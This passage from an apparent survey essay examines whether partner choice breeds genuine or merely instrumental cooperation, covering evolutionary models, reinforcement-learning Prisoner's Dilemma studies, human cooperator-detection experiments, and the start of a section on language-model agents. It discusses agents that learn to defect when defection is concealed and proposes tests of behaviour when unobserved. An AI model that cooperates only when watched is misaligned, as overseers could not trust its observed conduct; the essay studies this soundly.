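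Earlier work had shown that if all players know each other's preferences and respond rationally to them, evolution leads to *α* = *κ*/(2 − *κ*). When *κ* is 0.5, *α* is 1/3, which is moderate altruism. Two egoists each make an effort of 0.67 and get 0.444, while two of these altruists each make an effort of 0.75 and get 0.469. An egoist that meets one of these altruists gets 0.465, slightly less than another altruist would, because the altruist knows the egoist's preferences and makes less effort. Altruism is therefore favored here because it changes how partners respond. When *κ* is −0.5, the same formula gives mild spite, and both players do worse than two egoists would.

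The argument changes once agents can commit to a fixed action. Among these altruists, an agent that always makes an effort of 0.75 does as well as they do. It behaves like an altruist whenever it meets one, but it has no concern for its partner and doesn't respond to anyone's preferences. If such agents became common, an egoist could easily exploit them by making an effort of 0.69, which would earn it 0.473. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, with fixed actions allowed, altruism can still resist invaders in the weak sense that none does better, but it is no longer the only outcome that can. A population that always makes the egoists' effort of 0.67 can also resist them.

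In a single game, if working out a best response reduces fitness at all, agents that always take the same action outcompete agents that respond to preferences. The only stable population is then one that always chooses the level of effort egoists would choose. In this setting, evolution removes real concern for others even if no mimics fool anyone.

When agents play several games, responding to preferences can take fewer resources than relying on fixed actions. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate one for each kind of game, while an altruist can apply the same *α* to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the effort game. They imposed a penalty of 0.00001 for the ability to work out a best response, and a larger penalty for each separate number a strategy had to store. At 0.001 per number, the total penalty is 0.002 for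 an agent with two fixed actions and 0.00101 for an altruist.

With this penalty high enough, populations usually settled on a single value of *α*, which depended on the games they played. When players barely affected each other in one game, *α* became more positive or more negative as the effect in the second game grew stronger. An equal mixture of helpful and harmful games of the same strength led to some altruism. But when strong harmful games were mixed with weak helpful ones, a small proportion of harmful games was enough to make the population spiteful in both kinds of game.

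A general disposition can therefore survive because it is simpler, even when a special rule for each situation would earn more before the penalties for storage and computation. This matters for an agent that cooperates except when nobody can trace a defection, because it has to store and apply the exception as an extra rule. But the simulations don't include such an agent, and the reduction in penalties that sustained a general preference in them was less than 0.002 a round, so a secret defection worth 2 would easily outweigh the penalty for one more rule. The penalty per stored number also had to be large compared with the penalty for working out a response, up to about 150 times as large in one set of runs. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this may be realistic, since an agent develops a general method once but has to keep learning and recognising special cases.

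They suggest that reinforcement learners trained together might acquire other-regarding preferences for similar reasons, since developers often penalise complicated policies during training. Whether this leads to altruism, spite or neither would depend on the tasks.

Heller and Mohlin's argument that only efficient populations are stable also weakens if complexity reduces fitness. The secret handshake requires flexibility, and if flexibility reduces fitness more than playing a fixed action does, the first few newcomers do worse than the incumbents and die out before they can benefit from meeting each other. A population can then remain stuck with low payoffs.

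All these results assume that agents know each other's preferences, or the action the other has committed to. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have reason to send false signals about what they want. They justify the assumption by citing theorems that show that, in repeated play, players who start with suitable beliefs and update them on what they observe come to predict one another correctly. But if a mimic never defects where its partner can see, the partner can't learn from observation that it is a mimic.

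## What reinforcement learners acquire when they can choose partners

In the models in the last section, agents have fixed types, and the question is which types spread. A reinforcement learner starts without a type and learns its behavior from what has brought it reward. An experimenter can read the finished policy directly instead of inferring it from signals. In five papers, computer scientists had such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma and let them change partners. Cooperation emerged in all five under some conditions, but what the learners acquired depended on what they could observe and which policies the experimenters let them express.

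### How leaving makes cooperation pay

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* studies the one-number agents from the first section, each with a single probability of cooperating. It derives how much such an agent gains by cooperating under Out-for-Tat. In its version of the game, a player receives *b* if its partner cooperates and an additional *c* if the player itself defects.

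Suppose agents update their policies after every two rounds. REINFORCE credits each move with everything the agent earns from that round onwards. Cooperating in the second round only loses *c*, because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the first round also loses *c*, but it affects whom the agent meets in the second.

Let *m* be the average cooperation rate in the population. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability *m*. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too. A partner whose rate is *y* does so with probability *y*, and then cooperates again with probability *y*. Otherwise the agent draws a new partner. The chance that its second partner cooperates is therefore the population average of

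*y*² + (1 − *y*)*m*,

which works out as *m* + Var, where Var is the variance of cooperation rates, the average squared distance from *m*. Cooperating in the first round thus raises the expected reward in the second by *b* times Var. The total gain from cooperating is

*b* · Var − 2*c*.

The table applies this to three populations in which the average rate is 50%, with *b* = 12 and *c* = 1.

| Cooperation rates | Var | Next partner cooperates if the agent cooperated | Next partner cooperates if it defected | Gain from cooperating |
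|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 | 0.2025 | 70% | 50% | +0.43 |
| Half at 0.8, half at 0.2 | 0.09 | 59% | 50% | −0.92 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | −2 |

Variance in cooperation rates matters because it makes a single move informative. In the first population, a partner that has just cooperated is 95% likely to be a frequent cooperator and will cooperate again about 90% of the time, compared with 68% in the second. If everyone cooperates at the same rate, a partner's last move doesn't help predict its next one, and keeping that partner is no better than drawing another. The agents don't observe or infer any of this. The rule sorts partners for them, and it works only when a partner's moves are a good signal of its tendency to cooperate.

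If pairs always stay together, or always separate, an agent's move has no effect on whom it meets next, so cooperating loses *c* in every round and gains nothing in return. The paper proves that under either rule the average course of learning leads to a population that always defects, whatever mix of rates it started with. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation between lasting partners, but a one-number agent can't answer a defection with a defection, so the model leaves out partner control altogether.

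Reversing Out-for-Tat, so that a pair stays together only if both defected, gives exactly the same gain over two rounds. An agent that defects is then likely to stay with another defector, while an agent that cooperates always gets a newly drawn partner. Cooperation is therefore rewarded under any rule that gives cooperators better partners than defectors get, whether or not the rule rewards loyalty to good partners.

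### Why cooperation stops short

Out-for-Tat can raise cooperation in this model, but it can't make everyone cooperate all the time. As all the cooperation rates rise towards 1, their variance falls, and so does the gain from cooperating. The gain reaches zero when the variance equals 2*c*/*b*, which is 1/6 in the example.

In the model's equation, the pressure to cooperate can disappear early. If half the population starts at a cooperation level of 0.95 and half at 0.05, the pressure disappears when the halves reach about 0.97 and 0.15. Average cooperation has then risen from 50% to about 56%. Without some defectors in the population, cooperators gain nothing from being sorted away from them. Frank's mixture of types had a similar cause, since his cooperators stopped checking their partners once mimics were rare.

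Rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 1/4. The paper concludes from this that *b* must be greater than 4*c* for cooperation to gain ground over two rounds. That condition is necessary but far too weak, because putting 1/4 into the paper's own formula gives *b*/4 − 2*c*, which is positive only if *b* is greater than 8*c*. With *b* = 6 and *c* = 1, for example, the paper's condition holds, but even the most divided population possible has a gain of −0.5.

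Longer episodes relax the requirement, because an agent that keeps a good partner early benefits in later rounds. A lower bound in the paper's appendix implies that, at the greatest possible variance, *b* above 4*cH*/(*H* − 1) is enough when episodes last *H* rounds. This threshold is 8*c* for two rounds and about 4.2*c* for twenty, and it approaches 4*c* as episodes get longer.

These results describe the average course of learning. Real learners also respond to luck, which can create the variance that cooperation needs. In the paper's simulations, 1,000 agents learned over 5 million episodes with *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1. In the main runs, their starting rates had a variance of 0.05, for which the formula gives a gain of −0.05, slightly against cooperation. Under Out-for-Tat, the population still separated into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors, probably because chance differences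 between agents supplied the missing variance. In another set of runs, every agent started at 0.5. Raising the learning rate, which makes each agent react more strongly to its recent luck, was enough to support a cooperative cluster.

### Choosing partners by their last move

One-number agents follow an imposed leaving rule, but earlier work had already let learners choose their partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every agent two small neural networks, one for picking a partner and one for playing a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Each agent could see the last move of every other agent and pick any of them, and the agent it picked couldn't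 refuse.

The agents used Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and then corrects that estimate. The agents' reward came only from the game, with no bonus for being fair or kind.

The agents learned to cooperate only late in training. At first they picked partners more or less indiscriminately and learned to defect. By about episode 2,500 they had become better at picking partners whose last move was cooperative, but mainly in order to exploit them. In one run examined in detail, other agents overwhelmingly chose the unconditional cooperators at this stage, but these cooperators earned about as much as everyone else. Looking cooperative therefore attracts more partners, but it doesn't benefit an agent whose partners chose it in order to exploit it.

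Between about 5,000 and 10,000 episodes, more agents learned tit-for-tat, and exploitation became less rewarding. By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents that others picked had cooperated in their last round, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. After 15,000 episodes, it was the usual outcome. Agents that were paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting.

Choosers saw only one move by each agent, without its context. A tit-for-tat player that had just defected against a defector looked the same as an agent that had just cheated a cooperator, so fewer agents picked the tit-for-tat player in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this penalty while still benefiting from tit-for-tat players' punishment of defectors, and they earned the most in the middle of training. Partner choice based on a crude signal can thus work against partner control, although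 this society depended on both.

A defector could also look cooperative by accident. Each agent moved at random in one round in twenty, so a habitual defector cooperated about once in forty rounds and then entered the next round with a record that showed no defection.

A learner couldn't deliberately fake cooperation, because its only input during the game was its partner's last move. That left four possible policies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat reversed. A calculated mimic would alternate between cooperating to clear its record and defecting against the next partner, which requires remembering its own last move. Against unconditional cooperators, it would have averaged 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat players, it would have averaged 2, because after each defection the next partner would defect while the mimic cooperated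 to restore its record. Tit-for-tat might therefore have kept such mimics out, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Learning whom to leave

Agents in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) could leave a partner but could not inspect everyone and pick a new one. Twenty Q-learners played episodes of 20 rounds with the payoffs from the first section. Before each round, an agent saw its partner's last move and decided whether to stay. If either partner left, both went into a pool for random pairing. Each agent then saw its new partner's last move, which had been made against someone else.

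Earlier researchers had shown that cooperation could survive if they forced agents to follow Out-for-Tat. Leung and Turrini's agents had to learn for themselves when to leave a partner. They learned to defect in the first 500 episodes. Then, while most of them were still defecting, they learned either to always stay or to follow Out-for-Tat. They learned tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation only after these rules had spread. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and the figure settled around 85% in longer runs. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave nearly the same results. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar level, above 80%.

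They suggest that Out-for-Tat came first because it was easier to learn. Any agent benefits from keeping a cooperative partner and usually loses nothing by leaving a defector. Tit-for-tat is harder to learn because an agent has to give up the extra payoff of 2 it could take from a cooperative partner before it sees the benefit of keeping that partner.

An agent that has learned Out-for-Tat has learned to prefer cooperative partners, but this is weak evidence that it cooperates itself. A defector has even more reason than a cooperator to stay with a cooperative partner, since it collects 5 a round for as long as that partner stays.

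In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, another study from the same year, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini placed 1,000 agents in a network with an average of 30 neighbours each. Agents used Q-learning only to decide whether to cut a link. They learned whether to cooperate or defect by copying neighbours, more often copying those with higher total payoffs.

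In the hardest Prisoner's Dilemma tested, over 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps, whether or not cooperation later succeeded. The outcome depended on how often agents could revise their links relative to how often they copied another agent's conduct. If they revised links fast enough, cooperators had time to leave defectors, and the whole population came to cooperate. Agents that copied too soon copied defectors, who do best early on, before their partners leave them.

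Where defection prevailed, some agents then gave up Out-for-Tat and stayed with whatever partner they had. Leung and colleagues call this loyalty, but it needn't involve attachment to the partner. When nearly everyone defects, an agent that leaves a defector will probably be paired with another, so it gains little by leaving.

Imposing Out-for-Tat on all agents increased cooperation in most conditions, but unexpectedly reduced it when agents revised their links very quickly. Cooperators then dropped every defector before the defectors could copy them. This protected the cooperators, but because each agent always kept at least one link, it left isolated pairs of defectors with only each other to imitate.

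These agents could not mislead each other, because when two neighbours decided whether to part, each knew whether the other was currently a cooperator or a defector. The network therefore shows how partner choice works when no agent can signal cooperation while defecting.

### Defecting against strangers

In both studies of learned leaving, an agent knew something about a partner before their first game. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) kept the 20 agents and the payoffs of Leung and Turrini's experiment but gave agents no record of a new partner. An agent could have one policy for the first game with a partner and another for all later games, where it could respond to the partner's last move. It also learned separately when to leave after a first game and when to leave after a later one.

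Within 100 episodes, agents learned to defect against new partners, and they continued to do so. Most then learned to stay after the first game, whatever had happened in it, because leaving would only bring another stranger who defected. From the second game onwards, they learned to play tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, usually combined with Out-for-Tat or a rule of always staying. Mutual cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes. Agents paired at random learned to defect.

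Russell and colleagues compare the initial defection to the hazing of newcomers. It protects cooperation by reducing the payoff from each start with a new partner. A pair that defects once and then cooperates for the remaining 19 rounds of an episode earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 each, or 2.9 a round. An exploiter could instead defect along with its partner in the first round, defect again in the second while its partner cooperates, and then leave. It would earn 1 and then 5, an average of 3 a round.

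By this calculation, one round of hazing isn't quite enough. Russell and colleagues mention a theoretical result that agrees with this. If two players must start again after any deviation, and only the first round gets special treatment, this game has no cooperative equilibrium. In their population, however, many agents played tit-for-tat in the second game, so they answered the first defection with another. If half of an exploiter's new partners do that, its average payoff drops to 2, and it does better to stay with one partner and cooperate.

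Two rounds of hazing should be safer, because an exploiter would average 2.33 and a lasting pair 2.8. But when Russell and colleagues gave agents a separate policy for the third game onwards, mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. Most agents did learn to defect in the first two games and cooperate afterwards. The researchers think the larger range of strategies and the frequent switching made it harder for agents to learn which behaviour led to lasting reward.

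Some agents also learned a hit-and-run rule that nobody had designed. They defected in the first game, then left if the partner had cooperated and stayed if it had defected. Such an agent collects 5 from a trusting stranger and leaves before the stranger can respond, and its next partner knows nothing about it. Nearly 70% of agents defected in the first game and then either followed this rule or always stayed. Because almost no agents still cooperated with strangers, hit-and-run agents seldom had anyone to exploit.

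Of the five studies, this one comes nearest to letting a learner defect without later partners finding out, and the learners did defect. That rules out unconditional cooperation with strangers. It doesn't quite show that the agents cooperated only when it served them, because Gauthier's constrained maximiser would also defect against a stranger she expected to defect. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to pair trained agents with strangers they could recognise as sure to cooperate, and see whether the agents still defected and left.

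*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini, Santos and Musolesi, 2026) examines conditions between a full record and no record. In its Observer Model, a few third-party observations are enough to restore cooperation.

As with gossip among people, a small chance of discovery can deter an agent from defecting if it would lose many later rewards. But if a learner's input reveals which moves others will observe, it can learn to cooperate only in those rounds instead of in every round.

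### Choosing by a trait that is easy to see

All these agents judged partners by their conduct, which takes time to observe. Other features are often easier to see. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) examines what happens when an easily visible trait is correlated with a partner's suitability. Economists call it statistical discrimination when people judge an individual by the average of a visible group. Reinforcement learners chose partners for a social dilemma and came to rely heavily on the visible trait instead of the features that determined the outcome. They relied on it less when the correlation in the training population was weaker, and when they had recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier moments. But every kind of learner still discriminated substantially after training in a biased population.

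The reason is much the same as in Frank's example, where checking a partner reduces the payoff. Suppose 80% of green agents cooperate and 40% of purple ones do. A chooser that always cooperates gets 3 from a cooperator and nothing from a defector, so it averages 2.4 by picking any green agent and 1.2 by picking any purple one. Watching how candidates behave first would guarantee it a cooperator, but would take time worth 0.8 and leave it with 2.2, so it does better to choose by colour.

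Choosing partners by colour removes the reward for cooperating among the agents waiting to be picked. A purple agent finds no partner however reliable it is, while a green agent finds one whatever it does, and gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Although colour carries real information in this population, choosing by it favours green agents, and defectors among them, rather than agents that are committed or that take trouble to appear so.

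If the green agents are learning too, they will therefore defect more. Once fewer than about 73% of them cooperate, watching candidates becomes worthwhile, and conduct again affects which agents of either colour are chosen. This correction requires choosers to keep learning and to keep trying partners of both colours. A chooser whose training has ended will keep picking green agents after colour stops predicting cooperation, and one that never tries a purple partner won't discover that it has misjudged purple agents.

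The green beard in the earlier example failed because defectors could grow one. Defectors can't copy a fixed colour that way, but it still fails as a signal of commitment because agents keep it no matter how they behave.

### Taking away the exit

An experimenter can test what a learner has acquired by training it with partner choice, stopping its learning, and then either removing the option to leave a partner or hiding the learner's moves from later partners. The table compares the five studies on the points relevant to this test.

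| Study | What a learner could see of its partner | Could it conceal a defection from later partners? | Comparison without partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Last move, for every agent | Only by cooperating once afterwards, which it could not plan | A separate population, paired at random |
| Leung and Turrini | Last move, even against someone else | Only by cooperating once afterwards, which it could not plan | A separate population, paired at random |
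| Leung and colleagues | Whether it was a cooperator or a defector | No | Separate runs on a fixed network |
| Russell and colleagues | Nothing at first, then the last move | Yes, by leaving | A separate population, paired at random |
| *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* | Nothing | Yes, but its single number could not exploit this | Separate runs in which pairs always stayed or always switched |

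None of the five papers reports testing what trained cooperators do once they can no longer lose a partner. Each compares learners that had partner choice throughout with learners that never had it. This comparison is good evidence that partner choice, with these payoffs and learning methods, leads agents to cooperate when they otherwise would not.

Random pairing also removes both the freedom to choose a partner and the chance of a lasting partnership, without which an agent can't use tit-for-tat in the ordinary way. A population with fixed pairs would show how much cooperation comes from partner control alone. Anastassacos and colleagues report one such case, in which two learners that played only each other both learned to defect every time. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, fixed pairs did no better, but those agents couldn't retaliate.

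For the simplest agents, one can work out the result without running the test. A one-number agent that cooperates 97% of the time would continue to do so after its learning stopped, whether or not its partner could leave. It would pass only because it cannot detect the change. The tit-for-tat players are similarly limited, since their input shows a partner's last move but not whether the partner can leave or anyone else will hear about the interaction. They resemble the cleaner fish that kept holding back after the plates had stopped reacting.

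If the agents kept learning, the theorem about pairs that always stay or always switch would apply, and the one-number agents would drift, perhaps very slowly, towards permanent defection. Learning speed in the model is proportional to *x*²(1 − *x*)², where *x* is the agent's rate of cooperation, so an agent at 0.97 changes about 74 times more slowly than one at 0.5. An experimenter who watched only briefly could mistake this slow drift for a lasting commitment to cooperate.

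A more informative experiment would give the learner an additional input that shows whether later partners will find out about its move. Deciding when to introduce this input is difficult. If it varies during training and concealed defections earn more reward, the agent will learn to defect when its move is concealed. If every move in training is public, the agent's response to its first concealed round will depend on how its network generalizes to an input absent from training. One agent's result could be an accident of its network, so the experimenter would need to train many agents, conceal their moves in several ways, and check that they could tell a concealed move from a public one.

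## How well people read a partner's disposition

Partner choice can favour commitment only if choosers can tell genuine cooperators from instrumental ones better than chance. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people judge one another, mostly by letting them talk and then asking each to predict whether the other would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Guessing after a conversation

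In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 students, all strangers, into groups of three. Each group talked for half an hour, knowing that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, and could make unenforceable promises about how they would play. The students then played a game with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. Jeannette Brosig got a similar result in 2002 from 143 participants who talked in pairs for ten minutes at a time. In both experiments, anyone who meant to defect had a reason to pose as a cooperator, as mimics do when they compete for partners.

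Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined these two experiments with one by Reed and others and three of their own, about 700 participants in all. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation from someone who then cooperates, divided by the odds that a judge predicts it from someone who then defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. The pooled ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

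Results varied a good deal between studies. The ratio was 0.90 in one of the new studies, which had the largest groups, and 4.0 in another. Sparks and colleagues left out predictions about people who had openly promised to defect, because everyone gets those right.

### What a small advantage is worth

The pooled ratio of 2.19 represents only a modest ability to identify cooperators. If 75 of 100 candidates will cooperate and a judge trusts 60 of those 75, this ratio implies that the judge also trusts about 16 of the 25 defectors. The judge is then right about 69 candidates, compared with 63 if they had chosen the same number of people to trust at random. But someone who trusted everybody would be right about 75. Choosing a partner only from the trusted candidates raises the chance of getting a cooperator from 75% to 79%.

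This accuracy is too low for what Gauthier's argument requires. If people read cooperators and defectors equally well, a ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%, and the top of the confidence interval to about 65%. Frank, Gilovich and Regan paid participants $3, $2, $1 or nothing, the same payoffs as in Gauthier's worked example but on a different scale. In that example, accuracy has to exceed two thirds even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser.

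Gauthier's agents meet at random, however, and weak detection can matter more when agents choose their partners. In the earlier example, Ann, who never defects, averaged 3, and Bob, who defects only when nobody can trace it, averaged 3.2. If choosers trust Ann 80% of the time and Bob 65%, as in the previous example, and rejected candidates get nothing, Ann averages 2.4 and Bob about 2.1. If rejected candidates can try someone else, Ann needs 1.25 attempts on average to find a partner and Bob about 1.55. For a one-round partnership, Bob's extra 0.2 then outweighs his extra searching unless each attempt reduces his payoff by more than about 0.67.

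So 60% accuracy might be enough where rejection hurts. But that figure is for how well people tell cooperators from defectors in general, and it may not hold for Ann and Bob, who behave identically whenever anyone could find out.

### Face, manner and promises

Conversation gives people several kinds of evidence about a partner at once. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) separated them by varying what pairs of students could do before playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The table covers the 276 participants who followed the rules. Its last column shows how much higher people estimated the chance of cooperation for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

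| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated | Difference in expectation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (pairs met only afterwards) | 21% | 6 |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% | 16 |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% | 37 |

Seeing a partner's face for ten seconds didn't help. Talk without promises may have helped a little, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Only unrestricted talk made people clearly better at prediction. (The silent meetings were also much shorter, so the comparison can't show what two minutes of silence would have revealed.)

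Promises explain much of the improvement. Of 74 people who could talk freely, 61 made a promise and 54 of those cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none. A judge who trusted only those who promised would have been right 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a judge who trusted everyone. Promises were informative because most people kept them, so listeners didn't need to recognise false ones, which people do poorly. In a 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that judges were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

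People's advantage over chance can disappear when they have no opportunity to make promises. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them about the game. The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They correctly guessed how the others had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance and 136 if they had always guessed "cooperate". In 87% of cases, the guess matched what the guesser had just done to that person, so the students may have been projecting their own choice or justifying it.

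People who watched the conversations on video did little better. Viewers who didn't yet know about the game were right 228 times out of 409, compared with the 210 expected by chance. All of that difference came from viewers judging the opposite sex, which Manson and colleagues hadn't predicted. Viewers who knew about the game in advance performed at chance.

David DeSteno and others had reported more success with a different unannounced game, in which strangers who talked face to face predicted each other better than strangers who chatted online. They also found that people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face gave less. Manson and colleagues coded the same four gestures and found that the gestures predicted neither who defected nor who was expected to defect.

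The evidence on smiles is also mixed. Reed and others found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than people who showed contempt. But *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond*, a study of conversations, found that engaged smiling won the other person's cooperation without predicting the smiler's own. The researchers suggest that people give such smiles too much weight, or that the smiles may even be manipulative. If so, choosers who favour engaged smilers are rewarding a display that carries no information about commitment.

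In most of these experiments, people make a prediction but can't act on it by choosing a partner. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports one in which they could. Choosers more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect, so their selection would have favoured defectors. The researchers had expected people to choose no better than the base rate would allow, with errors falling equally on both types.

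### Acquaintance and record

People who know each other have more evidence to judge from. Pradel and colleagues had 122 pupils play an anonymous Dictator Game and then guess how much their classmates had given. The pupils had had months or years to watch one another, and their guesses were more accurate than chance. Anonymity removed the usual reason to look generous, so they were predicting something close to genuine cooperation as defined here.

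Other evidence on acquaintance is thin. Brosig had set aside the predictions of participants who already knew each other. Sparks and colleagues analysed these predictions and found that every one was correct, but there were few of them. In one of the newer studies, acquainted participants were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. In *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, people predicted how others would respond to dilemmas, laboratory situations and everyday life. Their accuracy fell well below their confidence, even when they were predicting their own roommates. They were most overconfident when they predicted something that few people did. A judge who suspects someone in a mostly cooperative group is making that kind of prediction.

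Knowing even one of a person's past moves can be more useful than seeing their face. In *Predictive mind reading from first and second impressions* (2024), Schniter and Shields asked 422 people online to guess how each of 94 students had played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some saw a silent video of two or three seconds, taken just before the student's decision. Others saw a photograph, a label giving the student's gender, or only an identification number. About 75% of the students cooperated in the first round. The judges correctly identified 60% of the cooperators but only 45% of the defectors, so they would have been right more often if they had guessed that every student cooperated.

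Judges guessed no better from videos than from photographs, and no better from either than from the gender label. Women had cooperated more often than men, as the judges expected, so much of what the judges learned from a face was the average for that student's gender. When they learned how each student and that student's partner had played the first round, they guessed the second more accurately in every condition. Seeing a face then improved their guesses further, perhaps because they had a specific act to interpret.

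In these experiments, accurate predictions depended mostly on promises and past conduct, and little on a stranger's face or manner. This weakens Frank's second stage, which needs involuntary signs of emotion to win trust. It fits better with the view of Baumard and colleagues, in which people also use conversation and gossip to choose partners, but an instrumental cooperator can also make promises and build a good public record.

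### Choosing by how someone decides

Choosers also pay attention to how someone reaches a decision, as in Tetlock's experiment about the hospital administrator. Jordan and colleagues (2016) let participants check how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. Others placed more trust in people who helped without checking, and those people were in fact more trustworthy. But participants were also more likely to skip the check when others could see whether they had made it.

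A small example shows why helping without checking how much it takes is informative. If helping means giving up 1 point on nine occasions out of ten and 10 points on the tenth, someone who always helps without checking gives up 1.9 points on average, while someone who checks can help only on the nine easier occasions and give up an average of 0.9. Not checking therefore makes sense for a person who would help anyway, or for one who gains more than 1 point per occasion by being trusted. The second kind of person will start checking as soon as nobody can see them do it.

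An agent's choice of partner may also be evidence of its own disposition. In *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions* (2022), Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues ask why people often prefer a partner who is willing to help over one who is able to help more. In their model, a cooperator receives *b* from a cooperative partner in each round and gives up *c* to help in return. A defector receives *b* only once, because the partner then stops cooperating. An able partner provides a larger *b*, but a willing one stays longer.

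If the able partner provides 6 for two rounds, the willing partner provides 4 for five rounds, and *c* is 1, a cooperator gets 2 × 5 = 10 from the able partner and 5 × 3 = 15 from the willing one. A defector gets 6 from the able partner and 4 from the willing one. Only a cooperator has reason to choose the willing partner, so that choice is evidence that the chooser is a cooperator. Choosing the able partner is weaker evidence of defection, because cooperators also do so if the difference in ability is large enough.

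Across nine experiments, people who chose willing partners over able ones gained a moral reputation, and others were more likely to want them as partners. Even participants who had picked the able partner for themselves preferred someone who had picked the willing one. Choosing a willing partner was a partly honest signal, since people who valued willingness gave more in an economic game and scored lower on a measure of manipulativeness.

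The model distinguishes agents that will cooperate openly from agents that will soon defect. Bob would choose the willing partner as well, because he expects to stay for all five rounds. Choosers don't always act on the preferences they express. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite research in which people claim to value niceness in friends but choose more popular or attractive people over nice ones. It is easier to signal that one values willingness by saying so than by giving up an able partner for a willing one.

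### Generosity with and without an audience

Competition for partners makes people more generous when potential partners can see them. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested this in 2007 with a cooperative game played for money. Participants tried to give more than others when this could win them a partner, and choosers picked the most generous participants more often. Observers were more sceptical of generosity when the giver had more to gain by faking it. Barclay and Willer concluded that public generosity can signal an intention to cooperate, but people sometimes fake the signal.

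Reuben and Suetens (2011) tested how much cooperation in repeated play depends on its later rewards, though without competition for partners. They recorded how each person played a Prisoner's Dilemma when the interaction might continue and when it would not, controlling for what that person expected the other player to do. People who cooperated most often did so strategically, for the sake of later rounds. By the definition used here, Bobs therefore outnumbered Anns among people with good public records.

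Sparks and colleagues point out that even pictures of eyes can make people more cooperative in an anonymous game. Students who have just talked face to face may likewise act as though their reputation will still matter after the game, whatever the experimenter has promised. Some of the cooperators in the prediction experiments may therefore have been protecting their reputation.

### Forecasting an act and detecting a disposition

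Correctly predicting one move in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker evidence of reading a partner's disposition than is implied by much of this research, which, as Vernarelli notes in *Predicting Altruistic Behavior*, treats play in the game as an indicator of altruism. He and his colleagues also used 24 separate choices about dividing money to classify participants as selfish or social. Selfish people cooperated much less than social people when they had to choose before meeting their partner, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the other three conditions. A listener could therefore correctly predict that a selfish person would keep a promise without detecting the selfishness that the money choices measured.

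Beating chance in a private game also doesn't prove that a judge can tell genuine cooperators from instrumental ones. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 are genuine cooperators, 30 are instrumental and 10 defect even in public. A judge who recognises only the last group will predict that the other 90 cooperate. If everyone then plays a game in which nobody can trace a defection, the 30 instrumental people defect too, and the judge is right about 70 people, compared with 58 expected by chance and 60 for someone who trusted everybody.

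A better test would hold the public record constant. An experimenter could have people play in public, then give each a private chance to defect at a profit, after checking that they believed it was private. The experimenter would then pair people with equally good public records, only one of whom had defected in private, and ask judges to identify the defector. Guessing would be right half the time. Repeating the private test with larger temptations and in unrelated tasks would show whether the judges had recognised a lasting disposition or a mood. Comparing judges who had only talked with the candidates to judges who were their classmates or colleagues would show how much acquaintance adds. None of the experiments described here matched candidates in this way, so their success rates don't show how often a chooser would pick Ann over Bob.

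## What language-model agents do under reputation and selection

The reinforcement learners in the earlier experiments began without habits, and each could respond to only a few inputs. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained to follow instructions. An experimenter describes the rules of a game in words, and the model replies with a move. It starts with habits from its training, which probably included discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can promise, threaten and gossip.

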